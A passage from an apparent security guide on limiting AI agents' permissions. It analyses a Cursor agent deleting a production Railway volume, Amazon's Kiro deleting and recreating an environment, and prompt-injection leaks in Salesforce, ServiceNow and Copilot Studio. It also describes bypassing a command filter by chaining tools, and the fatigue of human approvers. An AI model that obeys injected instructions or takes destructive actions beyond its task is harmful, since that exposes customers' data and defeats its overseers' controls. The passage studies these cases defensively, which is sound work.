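|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in all workspaces | Personal scripts |
| Workspace token | One workspace | A team's shared automation |
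| Project token | One environment of one project | Deploying a single service |
| OAuth | Whatever the user grants on a consent screen | Other companies' applications |

The token in the file was an account token. Abdelwahab admits that the screen for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

The scope explains why the request succeeded, but the damage also depended on how Railway handled deletions. When a person deleted a volume in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems by hand, Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data, and the customer could undo the deletion. When a program deleted a volume through the API, Railway removed the data immediately, and the customer could not undo the deletion. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always carried out any authenticated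 request because customers' deployment scripts relied on that.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups. Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Unlike a confirmation, the delay does not depend on anybody paying attention when the request is made. But somebody still has to notice within two days, and a deleted database may take a service offline in the meantime.

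Abdelwahab also wants agents to use Railway's MCP server instead of the raw API. With the MCP server, the user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may access, and no token is left on disk. The server's fixed set of tools keeps an agent from calling anything else, but the agent can still use one of those tools on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

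### Where the two accounts differ

Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the request, the token and the missing delay, but disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no scopes by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed" and that the token had the wrong one.

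Railway's documentation supports each of them in part. Project tokens are limited to one environment, so Crane was wrong about environments. But the three kinds of token differ only in which resources they reach, and none is limited to one kind of action, such as editing domains. Crane needed a token for domains, which probably belonged to the production site, so the narrowest suitable token was probably a project token for production. If the agent had found that token in the file, it might well have deleted the same volume.

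Crane reported that the backups had vanished with the volume, and cited Railway's documentation, which says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab said the deletion spread to the backups' records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. The full recovery shows that the data still existed somewhere, but for more than a day neither Crane nor, apparently, Railway's staff could tell that it did. A client deciding on Saturday whether to start rebuilding by hand was in the same position as one without backups.

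Abdelwahab and Crane also place the blame differently. Abdelwahab emphasises that the agent called a "legacy endpoint" and so bypassed protections Railway had already built. Crane blames Cursor for failing to enforce its own rules against destructive commands, but considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they affect every customer with production data there. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. He quotes at length from this text, which he calls the agent's confession. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to the command. The token's scope is much better evidence, because it would have allowed the deletion whatever the agent had assumed. Darren Guccione, head of the security vendor Keeper Security, takes a similar view in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to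 wipe*, calling the incident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy".

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to delete the environment and recreate it, and a 13-hour outage in mainland China followed. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, so Kiro had an engineer's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS would normally have required it. The Financial Times first reported the outage, citing four people familiar with it, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report.

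Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts.

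The Financial Times had also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about which part of the company was affected.

Amazon mainly argues that a misconfigured role can cause the same damage with any developer tool, or by hand. This is true of the permissions, but it leaves out how people and agents use them. An engineer whose role is too broad may never use the extra permissions, since few engineers would respond to a small fault by deleting the whole environment. An agent may try anything its permissions allow. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and no public data could disprove this.

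The phrase "broader permissions than expected" in the reply implies that nobody had compared what the role allowed with what the engineer needed, let alone with what Kiro needed. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

### The overlap rule

In both incidents, the agent could do whatever a particular person could do. A safer rule is that an agent acting for a user should have at most the overlap of three sets of permissions:

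P ⊆ A ∩ U ∩ T

Here A is what the agent's own account allows, U is what the user may do, T is what the task needs, and P is what the agent can actually do. An action missing from A, U or T is forbidden. At PocketOS, the task concerned only staging, and an account made for the agent could have been limited to staging too. Deleting the production volume would then have been outside both A and T, although Crane was allowed to do it. Because the agent used a stored token instead, only U limited what it could do.

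Some products already apply parts of this rule. According to Railway's page on scopes and consent, the scope an application requests through OAuth is only a maximum, so an application that requests an administrator's rights on behalf of an ordinary member gets only a member's rights. The user also picks the projects to share, which roughly specifies T. Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) reports that Supabase, another database host, checks the token owner's current role at every request, so a token loses access to a project as soon as its owner does.

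The earlier example of the clerk who asks the accounts-payable agent whether the bracket supplier has been paid shows how the rule works. Here we assume that the agent's own account can read payment records. The last column of the table covers a shared account.

| Action | Agent's own account (A) | Clerk (U) | The question (T) | Allowed by the rule | Possible with a shared account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
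| Read payments to the bracket supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read payments to other suppliers | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Create a payment | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Approve a payment | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Read salaries | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Each set blocks something that the others would allow. If the clerk asks the agent to create a payment, the agent's account allows it and the new task needs it, but the clerk may not create payments. The rule therefore blocks the request, which prevents the clerk from exploiting the agent's permissions to get around that limit (the confused-deputy problem). If the clerk asks the agent to approve a payment, the agent's account blocks it. And if the agent misreads the question about the brackets and starts preparing a payment, the task's permission set, T, should stop it even when the finance director asked the question.

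During the overnight run nobody is signed in, so it is less clear whose permissions should count as U. One option is to drop U and rely on A and T, but then the agent's own account needs very narrow permissions. Another is to use the permissions of the finance manager, who gave the standing instruction. The manager can do much more than the agent needs, so this adds little protection from day to day. But if the manager moves to another department, payments stop until somebody with the right authority renews the instruction. That is safer, but suppliers may go unpaid in the meantime, and an integrator who has dealt with this once may be tempted to use an account that never expires.

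T is the hardest set to enforce. Access systems store what accounts and people may do, but they contain nothing about the purpose of a request. For a regular task, the integrator can translate the purpose into a scope in advance. The invented manufacturer could issue one read-only token for questions in the chat window and another for the overnight run, which can create payments but not approve them. Open-ended tasks remain the unsolved case. More than 20 leaders and specialists interviewed by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all priorities in AI security. (Two of the companies behind that paper sell related services, which it discloses.)

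An agent that has only the permissions its task needs can still make mistakes, for example by paying €84,000 for an €8,400 invoice. Restricting permissions limits the kinds of harm the agent can do, but catching errors within the task requires a separate control, such as a cap on payment amounts.

### What a shared account does to the rule

Now suppose the integrator connects the agent through an existing finance account. The payroll export uses the same account, and so does an older program that approves small recurring payments such as rent. Those programs need the account to be able to read salaries and approve payments. The agent can then do all five things, as the last column of the table shows.

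The agent account's permissions (A) have grown to cover the work of three programs, but the loss of the user's permissions (U) is more serious. The payment system receives every request from the same account, so it cannot tell whether the clerk, the finance director or the payroll export is behind a request, and it cannot check the clerk's permissions. The limits set by the task (T) are also lost unless other software checks the task before the request goes out. The agent's account can also approve the payments that the agent creates, which weakens the approval step.

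Making the shared account read-only would not solve the problem. The software consultancy Evil Martians built an assistant into an application and gave it read-only access to the database. The company's *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (2026) reports that the assistant could still return peer-review scores. The application has rules about who may see which data, but queries sent straight to the database bypass them. Evil Martians solved this by making the assistant's queries obey the application's permissions while still allowing open-ended questions.

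A product's instructions can lead customers to connect several agents with one credential. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare offers a portal that connects agents to several MCP servers. Normally each user grants access individually, but an unattended agent has no user to do this. Cloudflare's *Service token support for MCP server portals* (2026) tells customers to turn off user authentication for each server, so that the portal connects with the administrator's credential instead. This is a reasonable way to connect a job that runs at night. But if several agents are connected this way, they all reach the server with the same administrator's credential, so the portal has to limit what each agent can do.

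### Separate identities and short-lived tokens

Giving each agent its own account restores A. It also lets an administrator cut the agent off without stopping other systems, such as payroll. Aaron Rose of Check Point, which sells security products, told ITPro that an agent is "a new kind of identity" that needs its own account and minimal permissions. The advice hardly depends on whether agents are a new kind of identity, since separate accounts have the same advantages for ordinary programs.

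A team token can undo part of this work. Railway lets administrators limit each person to certain projects, and the limits also apply when that person signs in through the API or the MCP server. A workspace token, however, gives access to everything in its workspace. If an integrator limited to two projects connects an agent by signing in, the agent can access at most those two, but it can access every project in the workspace if the integrator pastes in the team's workspace token instead.

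A separate account also doesn't help much if the agent can find somebody else's credentials. Even if Cursor's own account had given it access only to staging, the account token in the unrelated file would still have worked. An agent with its own account should therefore also run somewhere that doesn't store anyone else's tokens, such as a separate virtual machine.

Short-lived tokens reduce the risk from forgotten or stolen credentials. The example access token in Railway's login documentation expires after one hour. If Crane had used such a token for the domains, the copy in the file would have expired within an hour, and the agent would probably have found no working token. But a short lifetime offers no protection while the token is valid, and the deletion took only nine seconds. Only a narrower scope or a delay on deletion can stop an agent that misuses a valid token.

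Short-lived access tokens are inconvenient for long tasks, so OAuth also has refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Railway issues them only if the user consents. The integrator then has to store the refresh token safely, because leaving it in the same unrelated file would remove most of the benefit of short-lived access tokens.

An attack on Railway in October 2026 shows the danger of stored secrets. The attack, which Railway attributes to an outsider, was unrelated to PocketOS. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attacker obtained and decrypted customers' variables, which customers use for settings such as database passwords, in up to about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. A stolen password works until somebody changes it, whereas a one-hour token may expire before the thief uses it.

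Supabase offers much longer lifetimes. Its scoped tokens can last up to a year, according to Firerun. Supabase's *Developer Update* (2026) describes temporary database access for up to 90 days, with a specific role for each user. A 90-day token will still work after many consultants' projects have ended, but it is better than a token with no end date because somebody has to decide to renew it.

### Why integrators still choose broad access

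Sometimes a vendor doesn't offer narrowly scoped credentials for agents. On 10 August 2026, Supabase began offering a small group of users tokens limited to particular projects and permissions (Supabase, 2026). These tokens did not yet work with its MCP server, the route that agents use, so customers in the trial could limit an ordinary script but not an agent. Supabase told anyone who needed the server to create an account-level token, which the same announcement recommended against. The scoped tokens became available to everyone on 6 October and now cover the MCP server, according to Supabase's changelog.

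According to Firerun, the older tokens still work because the change did not revoke them. Their access also grows over time. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* warns that a full-access token covers every project its owner later creates or joins. An integrator who connected an agent when the client had only a test project may therefore have also given it access to a production database created the following year.

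Unclear screens cause some of the same mistakes. To create Railway's broadest token, a user selects "No workspace" from a menu. Someone who has not read the documentation could easily take this for the narrowest choice, since it seems to grant access to no workspace. Railway advises users to choose the narrowest token their task needs, but that advice is on another page.

Error messages can also lead people to grant wider access. The first test query in Railway's API documentation asks for the user's name and e-mail address, and it works only with an account token. In the support forum thread *API token doesn't work*, kkeril reported running this query and getting a "Not Authorized" error. Another participant recommended selecting "No workspace" in the workspace menu, which creates an account token. The original token may have been sufficient for the work kkeril had in mind.

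Two more threads suggest that users often don't know what they are choosing. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao learned that the task needed an account token, and had not realised that workspace tokens were different. In *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config*, veveeavatar was trying to connect an AI agent and knew of only one page for creating tokens. Three threads can't show how common this confusion is, but all three users were trying to get something to work, and none asked how to limit it.

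The evidence about deadlines is thinner and comes mostly from what people in the industry have told reporters. Nolan writes that companies push their engineers to produce more code with AI tools, often without proper oversight, and that some programmers let agents act without asking because it saves time. An integrator who has promised a working agent in a few weeks is under similar pressure. If a token is too narrow, the agent stops with an error during the demonstration, and the integrator has to fix it that day. The demonstration goes well with a token that is too broad, and any harm comes later, possibly after the integrator has left.

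Better tools can make it easier to start with a narrow token. When a Supabase token lacks a permission, the error lists what is missing, so the integrator can grant only that instead of switching to full access. But a Supabase token's permissions can't be edited after it is created, so the integrator has to delete the token, create another and install it again. Having to repeat these steps makes full access more attractive.

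## Tools, connectors and the content they bring in

Narrow tokens limit what each tool can reach, but an agent uses its tools together, so a set of tools can be unsafe even if each would pass a review on its own. The usual example is a data leak. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. Since the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow, anyone who can get text in front of such an agent may be able to make it fetch private data and send it out.

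The accounts-payable agent starts with two of the three. It reads a mailbox that anyone can write to, and it can look up purchase orders, which show what the manufacturer pays each supplier. It has no tool for sending mail. Suppose the integrator adds one so that the agent can answer suppliers who keep asking when they will be paid. Someone reviewing only the mail tool would see little wrong with it. But a supplier could now try to get the agent to look up a rival's prices and include them in its reply, even though the token for the purchasing system has not changed.

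The ways data can leave a system are easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send data to an outsider, even if it only loads an image or shows the user a link to click.

A tool can also give an agent private access without anyone noticing. An agent that controls a browser can use every site where that browser is already signed in. For example, one of OpenAI's agents got into health portals run by the Australian government, which began an inquiry in September 2026. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, the five models they tested used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. An integrator who lists only the tokens they issued would miss this access.

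### Which link to cut

Removing any one of the three properties stops the leak, but the agent's task usually requires one of them. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that reviews code from strangers. It has to read untrusted text, so the integrator has to remove the secrets or the network access instead. The accounts-payable agent has the same constraint because it has to read invoices. The manufacturer could accept mail only from known suppliers, which would keep out most strangers but not a dishonest supplier or someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox.

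The private data is easier to restrict. The lookup tool could return only the orders of the supplier whose invoice the agent is processing. Ordinary software, rather than the model, would identify that supplier. The agent could then reveal little more to a supplier than the supplier's own orders.

The integrator can also restrict the agent's replies. The mail tool could send only to the address in the supplier's record, using a fixed form with just an invoice number and a payment date, so that replies couldn't include anyone's prices. The agent could no longer answer unusual questions, but suppliers mostly want to know when they will be paid, and a clerk can handle the rest. For this agent, the fixed form is probably the least disruptive restriction. Restricting the lookup as well would protect the prices if somebody later replaced the form with free text.

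Meta has turned the idea into a rule of thumb called the "Agents Rule of Two". According to AgentWiki, an online reference on agents, the rule allows an agent at most two of the three properties in a session and requires supervision for any agent that needs all three.

Counting an agent's properties does not catch every danger. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which the security company's researchers used prompt injection to make a travel-booking agent reveal credit card data and book a trip for $0. The free trip required no private data and no message to an outsider, only the ability to change a price. Similarly, if the accounts-payable agent could edit suppliers' bank details, a supplier's e-mail might redirect a payment even if the agent could never send a reply.

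### Unsafe combinations inside one server

Tools on a single MCP server can also be dangerous in combination. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The command tool refuses dangerous commands, but it checks only the command's text, not the contents of any file the command runs. An agent can therefore write a blocked command to a file with the first tool and run that file with the second.

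A conventional code scanner is poorly suited to finding this because neither tool calls the other, and the connection exists only once a model or a user calls them in sequence. Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP, a program that looks for such connections. It locates the code behind each tool, and an AI model summarises what the tool takes in and what it can affect. The model then assesses, for every ordered pair of tools, whether the output or side effect of the first could feed the second. Ordinary code, rather than the model, then keeps only chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in an operation that could do damage.

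A set of n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The forty tools on a finance server form 1,560 pairs, while the three that the accounts-payable agent needs form six. Removing unused tools therefore makes a review of the pairs much shorter and gives the model fewer ways to go wrong.

The researchers ran the program on 10,121 servers collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools. These reports are unconfirmed, so their number is not a count of vulnerabilities. Analysts took a random sample of 100 servers, stratified by source and programming language, and tried to reproduce every report for those servers in an isolated environment. They confirmed 105 of 130 reports about single tools and 19 of 20 about chains. When they ran only the last tool of each confirmed chain from the same starting point, the effect occurred in none of the 19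 cases, so the harm depended on the combination of tools.

The 19 chains came from nine of the 100 servers, which suggests that the problem is fairly common but far from universal. The true share may be higher. A version of the program with looser filters found eight more chains in the same sample, but also raised many more false alarms. SCAN-MCP also examines each server separately, whereas a client may connect its agent to one server for mail and another for purchasing, and reviewing those two servers individually would not reveal the accounts-payable leak.

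Three existing scanners, including one from Cisco, reported no chains in the sample because the versions tested check each tool separately. An integrator whose tools pass such a scan still has to review how the tools work together.

### Servers that do not check who is calling

If a server does not check who is calling it, an outsider can bypass the agent and call the server's tools directly. Restrictions in the agent's own program do not prevent this.

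Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured how often this is possible. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices and sent each the opening message of an MCP session. They found 7,973 live servers, with one false positive in a sample of 100 checked by hand. Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth.

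The 40.55% figure is a sound count of servers, but most of those servers may not matter much. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One exception was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. A client's risk depends on whether it has a server like that one, which the percentage does not show. The study also does not cover servers inside a company's own network.

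Using OAuth did not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common kind involved dynamic registration, which lets a program register with a server without prior arrangement. But the 119 servers are a small and unusual subset. The team had to exclude 316 others because strict company access controls blocked its access, and those may well be better protected.

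A server may also authenticate someone once and then fail to check who makes later requests. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this "caller identity confusion". For example, some servers sign in to the messaging service Slack with a powerful token when they start, then use that token for every request, whoever sends it. As with a shared account, the overlap rule then no longer accounts for the individual user's limits.

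Huang and colleagues examined the source code of 6,137 open-source server projects. Their program traced the path from each tool call to any sensitive operation, such as reading a file or running a command, and looked for a check on the caller along the way. When they could not tell from the code alone, they ran the tool. They classed 2,846 projects (46.4%) as insecure because authorisation was missing or carried over from an earlier request.

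That figure counts projects whether or not anyone uses them. Of the 6,137 projects, 5,246 had at most 50 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, so many probably have few users. A server that runs on one person's laptop for one agent may also have no second caller to confuse with the first. The paper's breakdown by type of flaw does not add up to 2,846, so the exact percentage may be unreliable. The researchers separately examined 87 projects with more than 1,000 stars each and found that eight (9%) had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. The 9% figure is perhaps more useful to an integrator choosing a well-known server, although it covers only the most serious consequence of such problems.

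Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further and called the tools of live servers. Over four scans in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers and tested 414. The paper's most striking figures count different things:

- 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This is a count of servers, but many of them may use a token or key instead, so it is wrong to call them all unauthenticated, as the paper does in places.
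- 687 is a count of tools that appear able to run system commands without a credential, judging mainly from their names and descriptions. One server can offer several. In the largest scan, 41 of 464 servers had the critical rating that Padilla associates with such tools.
- 68 is a count of vulnerabilities that Padilla reported to maintainers after checking them by hand.

The two scans of live servers allow a rough comparison.

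| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No credential needed | 3,233 of 7,973 (41%) | 106 of 464 (23%) |
| No OAuth (includes servers with a token or key) | 5,545 of 7,973 (70%) | 380 of 414 (92%) |

Padilla found fewer servers with no protection but more without OAuth, so the numbers do not show whether practice got better or worse. The difference probably comes from the samples. Padilla also writes that the tests covered only servers reachable without authentication. If so, a high share without OAuth was almost inevitable, and the 92% figure is weak evidence about servers in general.

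Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later, which fits experiments and temporary deployments better than a company's payment system. The studies are good evidence that people often put MCP servers online without access checks, but weak evidence of how often enterprises do. An integrator can test the client's own server by calling it without a credential and then as two users with different rights. If the second user gets the first user's results, the server is not checking its callers.

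### Three flaws in enterprise products

Large vendors' agents do check who is signed in, but outsiders have still found ways to influence them through the content they read.

Salesforce lets companies put a form on their website where potential customers leave their details. These details go into the company's customer database, which agents built with Salesforce's Agentforce can read. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security company Noma Security found a flaw in this setup and named it ForcedLeak. An outsider could hide instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process the new entry, the agent would follow the instructions, collect data about other potential customers and send it out as part of a request for an image.

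This was possible because an agent reading text from the public could query unrelated records, and because Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses still contained an expired domain that anyone could have bought for about $5. Salesforce recovered the domain and began blocking Agentforce from sending output to addresses outside the trusted list. The Hacker News reported no theft from a customer, but it relayed advice to search existing entries for suspicious instructions.

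The fix blocked one route by which data could leave but left the combination in place. In April 2026, Salesforce patched another flaw in which text from a public form got an agent to return customer data, this time by e-mail, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Salesforce then made human confirmation the default for agents' e-mail actions, Claw Times reports. Willison observed in 2025 that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route the data takes out. This is quick and often sensible, but somebody has to find every route. If the agent had been able to read only the entry it was processing, it would have had far less data to leak by any route.

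ServiceNow sells software for handling IT requests and other internal work. Its agents can call on other agents when they cannot finish a task. The security company AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, tested this with a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. The user's ticket contained instructions for any agent that read it. When an administrator asked a harmless summarising agent to handle the ticket, that agent called on a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own. This happened even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was turned on.

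The attack relied largely on three default settings, which The Hacker News (2025) also lists. The standard models supported recruitment, agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team automatically, and the others could discover each new agent. The agents also acted with the rights of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow told AppOmni that all of this was intended and clarified its documentation, so customers have to change the settings themselves. AppOmni recommends putting agents into separate teams by task and requiring a person's review before an agent changes records or sends e-mail. AppOmni demonstrated the attack in its own tests and reported no affected customers.

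In the ServiceNow case, the data reached the attacker through a ticket they could read within the system, so blocking outside e-mail and web addresses would have made no difference. An integrator should therefore treat any record that a less trusted person can see as a way for data to leak.

An integrator may also overlook agents that came with the product. AppOmni's researcher later found a separate flaw in ServiceNow that involved impersonating users. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* reports that one built-in agent could at the time create records in any table, including a new administrator account. Such an agent could be run before a customer deployed it to a channel, which people had generally assumed was impossible.

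The third example resembles the accounts-payable agent. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets customers build agents without writing code, and the consultancy McKinsey had used it to build a customer-service agent that Microsoft presented as an example to follow. Researchers at the security company Zenity built a replica and sent it an e-mail with hidden instructions. It replied with customer data from Salesforce, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* attributes this to the trigger, which let an e-mail from anyone start the agent. Microsoft fixed the problem. No real customer's data was at risk, because the researchers attacked a replica.

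Microsoft patched Copilot Studio again in January 2026 after Capsule Security showed that text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, could make an agent e-mail customer data to an outsider. According to Claw Times, Capsule said in April that the patch had not fully stopped data from leaving.

Security companies found all of these flaws, and they have an interest in making them sound alarming. But their tests show that the products allowed the leaks, and the vendors changed software, defaults or documentation in response. The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a leak by e-mail or through a ticket looks like ordinary work. Aim Labs found a similar flaw, EchoLeak, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could leak data without the user clicking on anything. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that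 such flaws are "endemic" to agents that search documents and add what they find to the model's input. So far, later discoveries at Salesforce and Microsoft support that.

### How well current models resist

Newer models resist such attacks much better than these stories might suggest. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt exploits of shipped products, the exploits almost never worked on the five main models, though two of those models still followed other injected text fairly often. A client that can choose its model should take that into account.

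But an attacker can try more than once. Suppose a model resists 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 e-mails succeeds is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will probably resist it again. But an attacker can vary the wording, and sending 100 e-mails costs almost nothing. Willison makes a similar objection to filtering products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate that would count as a failure in web security. A mail tool that can send only an invoice number and a date gives the same protection however many times an attacker tries.

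### Tools that change after approval

A supplier can change a tool's description or code at any time, so a tool that passed any of these reviews may later differ from the version the client reviewed. The supplier may have a good reason for the change, such as fixing a bug. But it may also have been dishonest from the beginning, or an attacker may have broken into its systems. Security researchers call a harmful change after approval a "rug pull".

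The attack on the coding tool Cline combined this risk with the three properties from the start of this section. According to AgentWiki, Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort user-reported issues. The bot read issue titles written by strangers, had access to secrets and could run commands. An attacker used an issue title to steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software, and a malicious version was then released. Cline's users could have installed it even if their own settings were flawless.

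Pinning protects against such changes by tying approval to one exact version. For a tool that runs on the client's own machines, the integrator names the version in the configuration and stores a hash of the package. If the configuration names no version, the machine may install the supplier's latest release. A client that had pinned the previous version of Cline would not have received the malicious one automatically.

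For a tool on somebody else's server, the integrator can store a hash of the name, description and input schema at approval. Before every call, the agent's program computes the hash again and, if it differs, blocks the tool until a person has reviewed the change. A similar check worked in the replications by Wang and colleagues. The hash has to include the description, because a supplier can add new instructions there without changing the name or schema. Padilla's scan compared only names and schemas, so it could have missed such a change. It also waited only about 30 seconds between comparisons, or until it had called a tool, while a supplier can wait months before making a change. The scan doesn't show how often tools change in practice, because the 47 servers it lists under "tool poisoning" include some whose descriptions were suspicious from the start.

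A hash of the description cannot detect a change in the tool's code if the description stays the same. If the supplier of a currency-conversion tool starts keeping a copy of every invoice it receives, the manufacturer's program will still receive the same name, description and schema. The client can avoid this by running its own pinned copy of the server, if the supplier offers one. Otherwise it can only limit what it sends, for example by sending only an amount and two currencies instead of the whole invoice.

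Pinning also delays repairs. Zha and colleagues found an unsafe combination in a widely used browser-automation server. The maintainers first considered it out of scope but later patched it. A client that had pinned the older version would still have the flaw until somebody approved the update. The integrator therefore has to name someone at the client to review new versions, and that person needs enough time to examine each one before approving it.

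ForcedLeak showed that approved web addresses need the same upkeep. One domain was still on Salesforce's list of trusted domains even though its old owner no longer held it.

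## Human approval of agent actions

Narrow tokens, restricted tools and pinned versions limit what an agent can attempt. The accounts-payable agent can still propose paying the wrong sum or the wrong account, and the manufacturer relies on a clerk to notice. Confirmation prevented all harm in the replications by Wang and colleagues, but their simulated user never tired. A real clerk can catch these errors only if the request shows the exact action and makes its consequence clear, and if the clerk has the time and authority to refuse.

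A clerk approving a payment needs to see the supplier, amount and account that the payment system will receive, not the agent's description of them. If any of these changes after approval, the approval should lapse.

A reviewer can find it hard to see what an action will do, because its effect may depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who sees only this request will probably approve it, although it would send the auditor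 the raw rows, which the user had ruled out.

The time available for each request depends mostly on staffing, and the manufacturer's clerk has at most two minutes and 24 seconds. Authority is harder to see, because a clerk who is entitled to refuse a payment may still hesitate if every refusal brings a call from the supplier and a question from the finance manager.

### The 93% approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither post gives the number of prompts behind its figure.

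A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because the right rate depends on how many requests should be refused. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The coding tool Cursor uses a model to review some of its agent's actions. Cursor reports that this model, which cannot get tired, blocks only about 4% of them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they read at least some of what it shows them.

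Experienced users may also supervise differently. According to Anthropic research summarised in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Relying on interruption can work well for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it works less well for payments, because the money may already have left.

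Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people approving an agent's actions would refuse a dangerous one. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

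These results are much better evidence of fatigue than the 93%, but they also have weaknesses. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had little to lose. Each saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most of these prompts with a model.

People's own reports are more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything."

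About 77% of the same respondents look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so for requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible way to use limited attention on a computer, where a deletion looks different from a search. It helps the manufacturer's clerk much less, because a payment to the wrong account looks like the other 199 payments in the queue.

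Some users stop reading approval prompts, and others switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's August post. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

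### What the reviewer sees

An integrator chooses what an approval request shows, even though it can't do much about a clerk's boredom. To test how much the content of the request matters, Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

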